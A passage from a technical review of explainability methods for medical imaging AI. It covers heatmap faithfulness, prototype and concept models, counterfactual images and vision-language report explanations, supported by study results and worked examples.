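A heatmap could be poor even when the model was accurate. The model recognised tubes and other medical devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that either the model or the heatmap method could cause poor overlap.

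Newer results are similar. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of 520 findings from the same collection, the heatmap's brightest point was inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The convolutional network's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

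The result for hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray. To test how much of a heatmap's success comes from position alone, Qiu moved its box, without resizing it, to the centre of the image, to a random place or a short distance away. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met one loose standard for a match every time. Among the seven other findings, Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on three or four, depending on how Qiu measured overlap, and class activation mapping did so on only two.

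The test could be passed. On another collection, radiologists' boxes beat moved copies of themselves on between four and seven of the seven or eight findings tested, while the two heatmap methods beat their moved copies on two or three. Arun and colleagues had seen a related effect in pneumonia, where the average of all the training boxes, which is the same for every patient, located the disease better than seven of the eight heatmap methods.

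### Why good overlap does not prove faithfulness

Overlap compares a heatmap with a radiologist, whereas faithfulness depends on the relation between the heatmap and the model. Qiu's own method, PACE, shows how far apart the two can be. It multiplies the classifier's map by a second map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a disease label. Qiu then tested faithfulness by measuring how closely each map agreed with an occlusion map of the classifier:

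| Map | Overlap of at least 0.1 with the radiologist's box | Correlation with the occlusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 52.7% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

PACE found the disease most often but described the classifier worst, because half of its information came from a network that the classifier never used. That problem would remain even if PACE's advantage in overlap were reliable, though Qiu reports that the advantage disappears under other rules for drawing boxes. Mixing a good detector's output into any heatmap could improve its overlap while making it less informative about the model.

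Even 0.223 is a weak correlation. Part of the mismatch may arise because the maps are coarser than the occlusion test (7 by 7 cells compared with 16 by 16), and because of how the model's output changes when patches are covered.

Faithfulness scores can also improve without much change in overlap with radiologists' boxes. Researchers often calculate these scores by deleting the pixels a map marks most strongly and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls, then restoring the pixels and measuring how quickly it recovers. Shailya and colleagues' new heatmaps were about two to three times as faithful as Grad-CAM's by a score of this kind, on the same convolutional networks. The new heatmaps' overlap with the boxes was still only about 0.08.

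Chest X-ray models that answer questions in words often come with heatmaps of their attention weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared these heatmaps with occlusion maps, which show how much covering each part of the image affects the model's output. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, the correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17, so attention was slightly higher where covering the image had less effect. The fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers were the same without the image, and its occlusion map showed almost no effect anywhere.

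Sadanandan and Behzadan compared Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with radiologists' outlines, and the maps matched the outlines clearly better than chance. The other models' poor results therefore can't be explained only by the outlines being too hard to match.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make overlap a fairer test of faithfulness. An image editor alters the region an expert marked, and the test keeps only the cases where that region is shown to drive the model's prediction. A faithful map should then mark the same region. However, this leaves out cases where the model relied on something else, which is when a physician would most need a faithful map.

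### Training a model to use the right regions

Developers can also train a model to produce better heatmaps. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used X-rays from 3,578 patients on which experts had drawn boxes around the disease. They penalised the model during training when its attention did not match the boxes. They also trained it to produce more distinct attention maps for different diseases, which does not require boxes.

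Averaged over five training runs, the model detected 69.7% of atelectasis cases, compared with 64.9% and 63.8% for two other methods. A lower cut-off alone could produce such a gain, but the model also had the best overall AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off. Shu and colleagues found that the part of training without boxes had a strong effect, so the experts' boxes do not explain all of the improvement.

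The attention maps also matched the experts' marks better, as expected, since the model was trained to match them. This does not show that the model relies on the marked regions, because a network can learn to produce an acceptable map while part of its prediction depends on something else.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured overlap and faithfulness separately. Using 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, they trained a network to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%, and the share of the heatmap's total value inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

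Faithfulness showed no such trend. One measure improved from 0.73 to 0.78, another worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a third stayed at 0.57. Both changes are small compared with the variation between groups of patients.

For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the heatmap's brightest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. The networks may have used something other than the tumour, since earlier work on this collection showed that the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice can reveal the type of tumour. Training for more overlap between the heatmaps and the tumours could make the heatmaps look more reassuring without removing such a shortcut.

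### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether heatmaps expose a shortcut by adding one to the training images. They might put a small letter on most of the diseased images and few of the healthy ones, then confirm that adding the letter to a healthy image raises the trained model's disease score. Since they then know the model relies on the letter, they can check whether the heatmap marks it.

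A letter is an easy test for a heatmap because it occupies one spot. The side markers in the COVID-19 images were a natural example, and DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted them.

A cue that covers the whole image is much harder to see in a heatmap. Suppose a different X-ray machine makes every image from one hospital slightly brighter, which adds 0.25 to the score in each of the heatmap's four cells. A real lesion adds another 0.80 in one of them. The brightness adds 1.00 in total, more than the lesion, but the heatmap shows 1.05 at the lesion and 0.25 elsewhere. After scaling, these become 1 and 0.24, and a physician would probably conclude that the model had detected the lesion and little else.

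A patient's sex is another cue without a single location. Achara and colleagues checked for it by pooling the maps of all the test patients, which a physician looking at one patient's map cannot do.

The models in these tests took one image at a time. To test a multi-view model, researchers could plant the letter only in the lateral images. If the display works, the jointly scaled heatmaps should be brightest on the letter, and the Shapley split should assign most of the credit to the lateral view. Separately scaled heatmaps could mark the letter correctly and still show an equally bright spot on the frontal view.

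## Similar cases, named findings and altered images as explanations

A heatmap can mark the right place without showing what the model detected there. Prototype models compare parts of the image with stored examples, so the physician can see which examples each part resembled. Concept models output named findings before a diagnosis. Counterfactual methods alter the image until the model's diagnosis changes, and the alteration is the explanation.

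Prototype and concept models compute a diagnosis from the same examples or findings they display, so developers often describe them as faithful by design. But a physician may take those examples or findings to mean something the model never computed.

### Adding up resemblances

ProtoPNet, a widely copied prototype network, starts with an encoder that turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of features $z$. Every prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length. The network finds the patch closest to the prototype and converts the distance into a similarity, for which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the formula

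$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \exp\!\left(-\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2\right).$$

The similarity $s_j$ between an image patch and prototype $j$ is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. The score for a diagnosis is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j s_j$, where $w_j$ is the prototype's weight for that diagnosis. ProtoPNet gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and −0.5 for the others (Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*). During training, the software adjusts the prototypes and periodically replaces each one with the nearest patch from a real training image so that a physician can look at it.

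Take an invented wrist model with three prototypes:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to "fracture" | Adds to "no fracture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken bone edge | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Step in the joint surface | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Smooth bone edge | 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.25 | −0.40 |

Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives an 84% chance of fracture. A physician can see that the broken edge contributed most, find the matching patch on the X-ray and judge whether the two look alike.

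PIP-Net, a later design, allows only positive weights, so a prototype can add evidence for a diagnosis but never subtract it. This makes the sum easier to read, but it cannot show a physician that a finding counted against the diagnosis. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray version with 768 prototypes.

### A tree of prototypes

Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024) arranged prototypes in a decision tree in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*. At each branching point, the software checks whether any patch of the X-ray is close enough to one prototype. It takes the right branch if there is a match and the left branch if not, until it reaches an end point with a probability. The team trained a separate tree for each disease, with 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 branching points, on three large collections of chest X-rays.

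Larger trees were more accurate. On the NIH collection, the average AUROC was 0.779 for trees with one branching point and 0.853 for trees with 31, compared with 0.847 for an ordinary network. The smallest trees were also the least fair. With one branching point, the largest difference in sensitivity between an age group and the median group averaged 11 percentage points, and patients under 26 fared worst. With 31 branching points, this difference averaged 3 points. The smallest trees may therefore be the wrong ones to use, even though they are the easiest to read.

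A tree with 31 branching points compares each patient's images with only five prototypes, few enough for a physician to follow. But the NIH collection covers 14 diseases, each with its own tree, which makes 70 comparisons per patient. It is also harder to verify that a prototype is absent than that it is present, because the physician has to search the whole image to confirm that nothing resembles it.

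### Whole patients as examples

Software can also search an archive for patients whose images resemble the new one, as the CheXplain interface did. If the search happens after the diagnosis, the retrieved cases are a post hoc explanation and may not have influenced the diagnosis. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 486 medical studies, therefore excluded systems that only search a fixed archive.

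In *ProtoMedX*, Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues use similar patients to make the diagnosis. Their model sorts patients into normal bone density, moderate loss and osteoporosis, using low-dose X-ray scans of the lumbar spine. It stores six typical patients for each class and classifies a new patient by a weighted vote of the three nearest, with closer ones counting more. The physician sees who those three were and how much weight each had.

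Accuracy on this task was 87.6% from the scans alone and 89.8% with the patients' records added. Replacing the vote with an ordinary classification layer gave 89.6%, so the readable version was no less accurate. The task is somewhat artificial, though, because the scanner already reports the density score that defines the three classes.

Similar cases could be misleading for the lumbar stenosis model described earlier. If that model relies on age, the nearest patients with stenosis will tend to have old-looking spines, and their resemblance to the patient won't help a physician judge the diagnosis. Also showing the nearest patients without stenosis would help, since the physician might notice that they look just as similar.

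### What the model counts as similar

The distance between two lists of features may not match what a radiologist sees. Pathak and colleagues tested this with three prototype networks on 3,103 mammograms in which experts had marked the masses and calcium deposits. For each prototype, they took the ten training patches that matched it best. Only 28–36% of prototypes, depending on the network, had a marked abnormality in any of the ten.

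Even these prototypes rarely represented a single feature. On average, the most common type of abnormality, mass or calcification, appeared in only 22–37% of a prototype's ten patches. Other prototypes matched normal tissue, the edge of the image or the black background, and still had some influence on the diagnosis. Normal tissue may be reasonable evidence that a breast is healthy, but the black background has no diagnostic value. ProtoPNet also used about 398 of its 400 prototypes for each image, far too many for anyone to look through, while PIP-Net used about 27.

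Le and colleagues point out that in a deep network, the features of a displayed patch also depend on pixels well outside it. A box around a piece of bone could therefore have a high similarity score because of a nearby side marker. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues show ProtoPNet examples in which a clear prototype had a diffuse heatmap and a blurred one had a sharp heatmap, so how clear a prototype looks is a poor guide to how precisely it locates anything.

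Le and colleagues describe several remedies:

- Proto-BagNet uses an encoder whose patches depend only on small areas of the image.
- Prototypical Relevance Propagation traces a similarity back through the network to the pixels that produced it.
- IAIA-BL, a mammography model, penalises prototypes during training when they respond to areas that doctors have marked as irrelevant.
- In work on bone X-rays and skin images, PIP-Net let clinicians switch off a prototype that represented a shortcut by setting its weight to zero.

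The last remedy is possible because a model's prototypes, unlike its heatmaps, are a fixed set. A radiologist can inspect all of them once, before anyone uses the model. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a radiologist's assessment of this kind for a breast mass model. However, switching off one prototype may not be enough if others carry the same shortcut.

An occlusion test on the matched patch can check whether an explanation is faithful, but few researchers run one. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations based on parts of images or whole cases, and only four of the 26 tested whether they were faithful. Some prototype networks also combine their score with that of a black-box model, so the prototypes explain only part of the answer.

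### Prototypes for several views

The simplest extension keeps separate prototypes for each view. Chen and colleagues did this even for the two kinds of frontal chest X-ray, where the beam enters from the front or the back, so that each explanation would use examples taken the same way as the patient's image. MUP-Net, from *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, has a separate network for each of three kinds of ultrasound image. It shows radiologists an overall cancer risk and six scores for how much individual matches contributed.

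Separate prototypes can combine evidence from different places. A CC view might match a "spiky mass" prototype 2 cm behind the nipple while the MLO view matches one 6 cm behind it. If both similarities are 0.9, the model adds 1.8 in favour of cancer, although the two patches can hardly be the same mass. A prototype made of a matched pair would avoid this:

$$s_j=\max_{(a,b)\in M}\ \exp\!\left(-\lVert z_a-p_j^{\text{CC}}\rVert^2-\lVert z_b-p_j^{\text{MLO}}\rVert^2\right)$$

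Here $M$ contains only pairs of patches that could show the same tissue, for example those at a similar depth. The formula multiplies the two similarities, so if the best partner for the mass in the CC view has a similarity of 0.1, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. $M$ could come from a network like the one in *Mammography Dual View Mass Correspondence* (2018), which takes one patch from each view and predicts whether they show the same lesion.

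But a model should not rely on paired prototypes alone, because they would give a score close to zero to any cancer that shows in only one view. A sensible model would have both paired and single-view prototypes, and show the physician which kind matched.

*A Mixture of Views Network* (2018) offers another way to handle a poor view. Each view produces its own prediction, and a small network that takes both views as input sets the weight of each prediction. If the CC view gives 0.9 with a weight of 0.7 and the MLO view gives 0.2 with a weight of 0.3, the result is 0.69. Each view's prediction could come from prototypes. The weights would be visible, but the reasons for them would not, and faint signs in the two views could not combine into a stronger prediction.

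Comparing a patient's images with each other may be more useful than comparing them with stored examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 studies, six of them on models interpretable by design. One of these models, AsymMirai, estimates cancer risk from local differences between the left and right breasts. A spine model could similarly match each vertebra across the flexion and extension images, then measure the differences.

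### From findings to a diagnosis

A concept model predicts named findings from the image and computes the diagnosis from those findings alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to knee X-rays. Its model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the knee about as accurately as an ordinary network did.

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) used 11 concepts and six diagnoses, one of which is "no relevant finding". A radiologist rated the link between each concept and each diagnosis as strong, weak or absent. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link with cardiac failure and none with pneumonia. The model can adjust the strength of a link during training but cannot add one that the radiologist rated absent.

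The links run from disease to finding. The chance that a finding is present is

$$P(\text{finding})=1-(1-\lambda)\prod_{j}(1-\eta_j),$$

where the product covers the diseases the patient has, $\eta_j$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$, and $\lambda$ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the findings to the diseases.

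Suppose 20% of patients have cardiac failure and $\lambda$ is 0.1 for every finding. Suppose also that cardiac failure has a strong link of 0.7 with an enlarged heart and a weak link of 0.1 with pleural disease (changes in the lining of the lungs). These values are close to the averages the model learned for strong and weak links. An enlarged heart appears in 73% of patients with cardiac failure and 10% of those without, so it multiplies the odds of cardiac failure by 7.3. Its absence multiplies them by 0.27/0.90, or 0.3. Pleural disease multiplies them by 1.9.

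If the model reports both findings, the odds are 0.25 × 7.3 × 1.9 ≈ 3.5, a probability of 78%. If a radiologist then notices that the heart looks wide only because the patient had not breathed in fully, and changes "enlarged heart" to absent, the odds become 0.25 × 0.3 × 1.9 ≈ 0.14, a probability of 12%. With a heatmap, the radiologist could disagree but would have no way to enter the correction.

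This example covers one disease, but the real model accounts for every combination of diseases. If the patient probably has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the effusion already explains the pleural finding, so that finding is weaker evidence of cardiac failure.

The radiologist's table seems to have helped. Rafferty and colleagues' model reached an average AUROC of 0.797, while a version that could learn any link reached 0.763. The unrestricted version also learned some absurd links, including a fairly strong one from pneumothorax to "unremarkable".

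The main difficulty with this design is that someone has to label the findings in thousands of images. Rafferty and colleagues extracted these labels from written reports using a radiologist's list of phrases. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) instead starts the model with medical knowledge about how findings relate to diagnoses. This model was tested on breast masses, calcifications and lung nodules, with findings labelled for at most a fifth of the cases. It predicted findings better than a standard concept model and diagnosed nearly as well as a black-box model.

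### Which view can establish a finding

Rafferty and colleagues used one frontal image per examination. The model in *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) handles several views by scoring every concept in each view and then merging the scores with a small network. This produces one score per concept, which is convenient for a physician but hides which view it came from. Displaying the scores for each view beside the merged one would solve this.

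Deciding what to conclude when views disagree is harder. The chest model in *Automatic Radiology Report Generation based on Multi-view Image Fusion* (2019) was penalised during training whenever its frontal and lateral predictions differed. The penalty makes sense for an enlarged heart, which should show in both views, but not for a small lesion behind the heart, where the two views ought to differ.

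Some recent mammography systems require a finding to appear in both views. The instructions in *MammoWise* (2026) include a warning that a mass visible in only one view may be overlapping tissue. *MammoClaw* (2026) lets an AI agent assign the two most suspicious categories only if the finding appears in both views. This rule would reduce false alarms but also downgrade cancers that show in only one view. *M&M* (2023) notes that a finding can look harmless in one view and suspicious in the other.

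A better rule would depend on the finding. Suppose the frontal view reveals 20% of nodules behind the heart and the lateral view reveals 80%, each view gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without a nodule, and the errors are independent. If only the lateral view is positive, the odds of a nodule are multiplied by (0.80/0.95) × (0.80/0.05) ≈ 13, which raises a 10% chance to 60%. A rule requiring both views to be positive would dismiss the nodule. The radiologist's table could include these figures in an extra column for each view, so the physician could see why a clear frontal image had counted for so little.

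### Hidden information in concept scores

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information other than the finding it names. Suppose a network gives the same heart a score of 0.81 for enlargement at one hospital and 0.79 at another. A physician would read both scores as about 80%. But if the next stage multiplies the score by 100, the difference of 0.02 changes the odds of disease about sevenfold. The model would then be using the hospital to predict disease, while its explanation named heart enlargement.

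Leakage is most likely when developers train both stages together, because the network can then become more accurate by encoding extra information in the scores. Rafferty and colleagues trained the network for findings separately, so its training doesn't reward this. Their second stage still receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings, so some extra information could pass through. Rounding every score to yes or no would reduce that information, but it would also treat doubtful findings as certain. The radiologist's table also limits leakage, because information leaked through a concept's score can reach only the diagnoses linked to that concept.

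Some concepts come close to restating the diagnosis. In Rafferty and colleagues' table, "infection" is strongly linked only with pneumonia, and a physician learns very little from "pneumonia, because of infection". *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) tested a method that looks for the concepts that would change a normal result into a disease. When the list of concepts included the disease's own name, that name came first for 98–100% of images. Rafferty and colleagues also took the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports, so part of the agreement between them may reflect how radiologists write.

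Even without leakage, a concept score does not show how the network recognised the finding. The network could infer "absent lung markings" from the presence of a chest drain. Le and colleagues describe a Locality-aware concept model that learns a prototype for each concept to show where it appears. Showing the location is more useful than only naming the concept, but using prototypes brings back the doubts about similarity.

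### Five thousand patterns without names

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) searched a trained chest X-ray classifier for patterns it might already use, without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained 100 sparse networks to reproduce the classifier's internal features. Each network had 15,000 units but only 32 could be active at a time, a limit meant to make each unit respond to one recognisable thing.

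Tang and colleagues kept about 5,000 of these 1.5 million units, choosing those that responded consistently to similar images. They sorted them into groups such as heart (800), lungs (1,500), medical devices (400) and image artefacts (500). A weighted sum of 20–50 units predicts each of five findings. A physician could look at the ten training images that activate a unit most strongly. An auditor might learn more, for example by checking whether any medical device unit adds to the score for a disease.

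The explanations are unfinished because Tang and colleagues have not yet named the patterns. They plan to have a language model write the names and a radiologist check them. They call the readable classifier competitive but report accuracy only for the original classifier, which averages 88%.

The sparse networks also have a serious data leak, because they receive the radiologist's written report together with the image, and the diagnostic labels come from the same reports. A pattern that seems to detect fluid around the lungs may partly detect the word "effusion" in the report. In a clinic, the software would run before anyone had written a report. Training on images alone would be the obvious remedy.

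### What these models cost in accuracy

| Study | Images | Interpretable model, AUROC | Opaque model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Mammograms, CBIS-DDSM | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pathak and colleagues | Mammograms, Vietnam | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Pathak and colleagues | Mammograms, China | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chest, NIH | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chest, Stanford | 0.810 | 0.805 |
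| Chen and colleagues | Chest, Boston | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| Rafferty and colleagues | Chest, Boston | 0.797 | 0.683 |

The rows for Pathak and colleagues compare the best of three prototype networks with the best of three opaque ones, and those for Chen and colleagues use the largest trees. Most of the differences are about as small as the variation between training runs, which gives some support to Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, even for images.

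The large advantage in the last row is probably misleading. The concept model was trained on 11 extra labels per image that the opaque model never received. The opaque model was also weak compared with Chen and colleagues' opaque network, which scored 0.833 on X-rays from the same hospital, although with different labels.

All of these interpretable models take one image at a time. In Sloan and colleagues' chest study, adding a second view raised AUROC by 0.022, which is larger than almost any gap in the table. A hospital that replaced a good two-view black box with a one-view prototype model might therefore lose more accuracy from dropping the second view than from switching to an interpretable model.

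### Altering the image until the diagnosis changes

A counterfactual explanation can be computed for a black box, so it has no cost in accuracy. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for image $x$ and $t$ is the cut-off, the method looks for

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\, d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')<t,$$

the most similar image that the model would clear. Changing pixels directly does not work well, because tiny changes that nobody can see may be enough to flip a network. Most methods therefore use an image generator. They compress the X-ray into a short code, shift the code in the direction that lowers the score, and have the generator draw the new image. They repeat this until the diagnosis changes.

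The altered image can be shown beside the original or, as in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), in an animation that morphs one into the other. If the heart shrinks as the diagnosis disappears, the physician learns that its size mattered to the model, which a bright patch over the heart would not show. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the approach is especially suited to negative results. A healthy image has no tumour to mark, but the software can draw what would have made the model report one.

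An altered image is a faithful explanation in a limited sense, since the model's answer really does change, but the generator may have changed several things at once. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and a model gives the collapse a score of 0.90. The score falls to 0.20 for an altered image with neither. The physician will notice the healthy lung and assume that the model had detected the collapse. But removing only the drain might lower the score to 0.30, while removing only the collapse might lower it to 0.80, which would mean that the model had relied mostly on the drain.

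Generators tend to make such combined changes because they learn from images in which the features occur together. RoentMod often enlarged the heart when it added a different disease. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) limits the problem in three ways. The user chooses which concept to switch on or off, a mask confines the change to the most relevant region, and a penalty keeps the new image close to the original. But a mask cannot separate two features in the same place, such as a drain lying across the collapsed part of a lung.

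Precise alterations are also useful for auditing. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to make small, local changes and tested it on three collections of chest X-rays. They used its images to detect a shortcut in a classifier and to reduce the classifier's dependence on that shortcut.

### Altering two views of one patient

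If software removes a tumour from the frontal view but leaves it in the lateral view, the two images no longer show anatomy that a patient could have. A multi-view model may then change its answer because the views contradict each other. The software has to remove the tumour from both views, at the same height, and restore whatever lay behind it in each.

Altering a three-dimensional scan and computing both X-rays from it would guarantee that the two views are consistent. Dabboussi and colleagues computed X-rays from unaltered CT scans to learn matching. Most patients who have an X-ray have no CT scan, so this method would work better for auditing a model than for explaining a diagnosis. Without a scan, a generator could produce both views from one shared code, and a matching network could check that the changes in the two views correspond.

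Altered views could also serve as the replacement images in the Shapley calculation. A lateral view altered to remove the tumour still shows the same body, unlike another patient's image. The software could score the original pair, then the pair with only the frontal view altered, only the lateral view altered, and both altered. The two mixed pairs would still be inconsistent, but much less so than a pair of images from two different people.

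Between flexion and extension images, the bones should change position but keep their shape, so a generator that removed the slip by reshaping a vertebra would give the wrong explanation. A simpler method would be to cut out the vertebra in the flexion image and slide it back a millimetre at a time until the diagnosis changed. If the model stopped reporting instability when the slip fell below 3 mm, the physician could measure the slip on the original images and decide whether 3 mm was a reasonable limit.

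## Written explanations from language models

Radiologists explain their diagnoses in sentences, and language models can write similar explanations. For example, "The angle at the base of the left lung is blunted, which suggests fluid" gives a finding, its location and a conclusion, which a physician would have to work out from a heatmap. But a model can write this sentence even if the finding played no part in its diagnosis or is not in the image.

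### From an image to a sentence

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. In *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026), a chest X-ray model from August 2026, a small network called an adapter converts the encoder's features into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted image together with an instruction $q$, such as "describe the findings", and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is

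$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},I,q),$$

where $I$ is the image and $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. If there are several views, the software can feed in their features one after another, with words between them as labels. Harrison.Rad 1.5, which its developers describe in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), accepts images and text mixed in this way. It covers most types of X-ray, including mammograms.

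Each token depends on the words before it as well as on the image. In an invented example, a model that has written "small right pleural" gives "effusion" a probability of 97% with the X-ray and 95% without it. The image had more influence a few words earlier, when the model wrote "small" rather than "no".

Ranjit and colleagues point out that ordinary training also treats a swap of "yes" and "no" like any other wrong word, regardless of what the error would mean for the patient. They therefore added a training stage that rewards correct answers and clinically accurate reports. This raised their model's accuracy on a large set of chest X-ray questions from 90.8% to 94.0%.

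### Reports, justifications and reasoning

A report describes what the image shows but may not link its findings to a diagnosis. A justification makes that link, but the software writes it after producing the diagnosis, so the text cannot affect the result. When a model writes its reasoning before the diagnosis, the reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can change the diagnosis.

Early work took explanations of diagnoses from radiology reports. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) searched 227,827 reports for sentences that explained a diagnosis, using phrases such as "compatible with" and known links between findings and diseases. They collected 38,003 explanations, all for frontal images, in a dataset called MIMIC-NLE and trained three models on it. A clinician rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5. The best model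 averaged 2.90. The radiologists' own sentences averaged only 3.20, partly because some referred to earlier X-rays that the clinician could not see.

A model trained on radiologists' explanations learns how they justify a diagnosis, which may not be how the classifier reached it. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, March 2026) tries to correct this. During training, the method generates an image from each explanation and runs the classifier on that image. It penalises the explanation if the classifier's features or prediction differ from those for the original X-ray. For example, if the classifier had responded to a chest drain but the explanation described a collapsed lung, the features should not match. The method needs only five human-written explanations per diagnosis, to keep the wording natural.

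However, the software draws the image from a list of numbers that represents the sentence, and only later turns that list into words. The numbers could include details of the X-ray that the words leave out, much as a concept score can include more information than the finding it names.

Rio-Torto and colleagues tested faithfulness by having another model locate the region each explanation described, then covering that region and rerunning the classifier. The prediction changed in 91.5% of cases, or 95.7% when they had trained the classifier and the explanations together. An older method that imitates radiologists' explanations scored 97.6%, although it was explaining a different classifier. A variant without the faithfulness penalties, which wrote very similar sentences for each diagnosis, scored 94.7%. The test therefore barely distinguishes faithful explanations from generic ones. Covering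 almost any large region may change the prediction, which could be checked by covering random regions.

In *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025) used examples of reasoning from GPT-4.1, a general model, to train their own model, DeepMedix-R1, to reason before answering. They gave GPT-4.1 each X-ray with the correct answer and asked for the steps in between, then trained DeepMedix-R1 on 3,900 of the results. The examples therefore justify an answer that was already known, although they are written as if the reasoning had led to it.

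*CheXthought*, released in April 2026, collects reasoning from people instead. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries think aloud while reading chest X-rays and drag the cursor over whatever they were discussing. It contains 103,592 accounts of 50,312 X-rays and 6.6 million cursor points. These points show where people chose to point. Nobody tracked their eyes, although the points are sometimes loosely called gaze data.

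Sharma and colleagues trained copies of one model on different kinds of text and tested them on 600 X-rays from two other collections:

| Training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written by GPT 5.2 | 25.0% |
| Ordinary radiology reports | 50.5% |
| Radiologists' spoken reasoning | 52.3% |
| Spoken reasoning with cursor points | 62.7% |

Training on radiologists' reasoning worked much better than training on a language model's reasoning, but barely better than training on ordinary reports. Adding the cursor points helped more, and three radiologists judged that the model also described the locations of findings more accurately. However, its Grad-CAM maps did not move closer to the places where radiologists had pointed, as the average correlation fell from 0.083 to −0.004. Grad-CAM has faults, but this result provides no evidence that the model relied more on the places it had learned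 to write about.

### Tying sentences to boxes and measurements

A physician can check a sentence more easily if it comes with a box on the image. DeepMedix-R1 writes box coordinates into its reasoning as ordinary text. During training, Zhu and colleagues rewarded it for each coordinate it wrote and penalised it for coordinates outside the image, but this part of the reward did not depend on whether the box was in the right place. Physicians who compared 210 examples strongly preferred DeepMedix-R1's reasoning to a general model's, so the text was at least more plausible.

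CARE-X learned to place boxes from examples with known positions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its boxes overlapped the reference boxes by an average of 0.60 for normal anatomy, but only 0.27 for abnormalities. A physician could use such a box to find the right area, but not to judge the size of a lesion.

A separate model can also add boxes afterwards by searching the image for the region that best fits a sentence. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, warn that such a model may mark a plausible region even when nothing there supports the sentence. For example, if the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung when there is none, the box may still correctly surround that area.

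A hospital also cannot make the model more cautious by lowering a cut-off if the model only writes text, because a sentence such as "no abnormality" gives no probability. Ranjit and colleagues added a separate output that gives the probability of an abnormality. At a cut-off of 0.5, it had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 65.6%. At 0.6, sensitivity fell to 85.5% and specificity rose to 81.3%. A hospital could choose the lower cut-off for screening. However, the sentence and the probability come from different outputs, so they could contradict each other.

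For diagnoses that depend on size, Ranjit and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and gave it measuring tools. To check for an enlarged heart, the tools work as follows:

1. They outline the heart and lungs.
2. They measure the width of the heart and the width of the chest.
3. They divide the first width by the second.
4. They compare the ratio with a limit, which is 0.50 if the beam entered from the back and 0.55 if it entered from the front, because the heart looks larger from the front.

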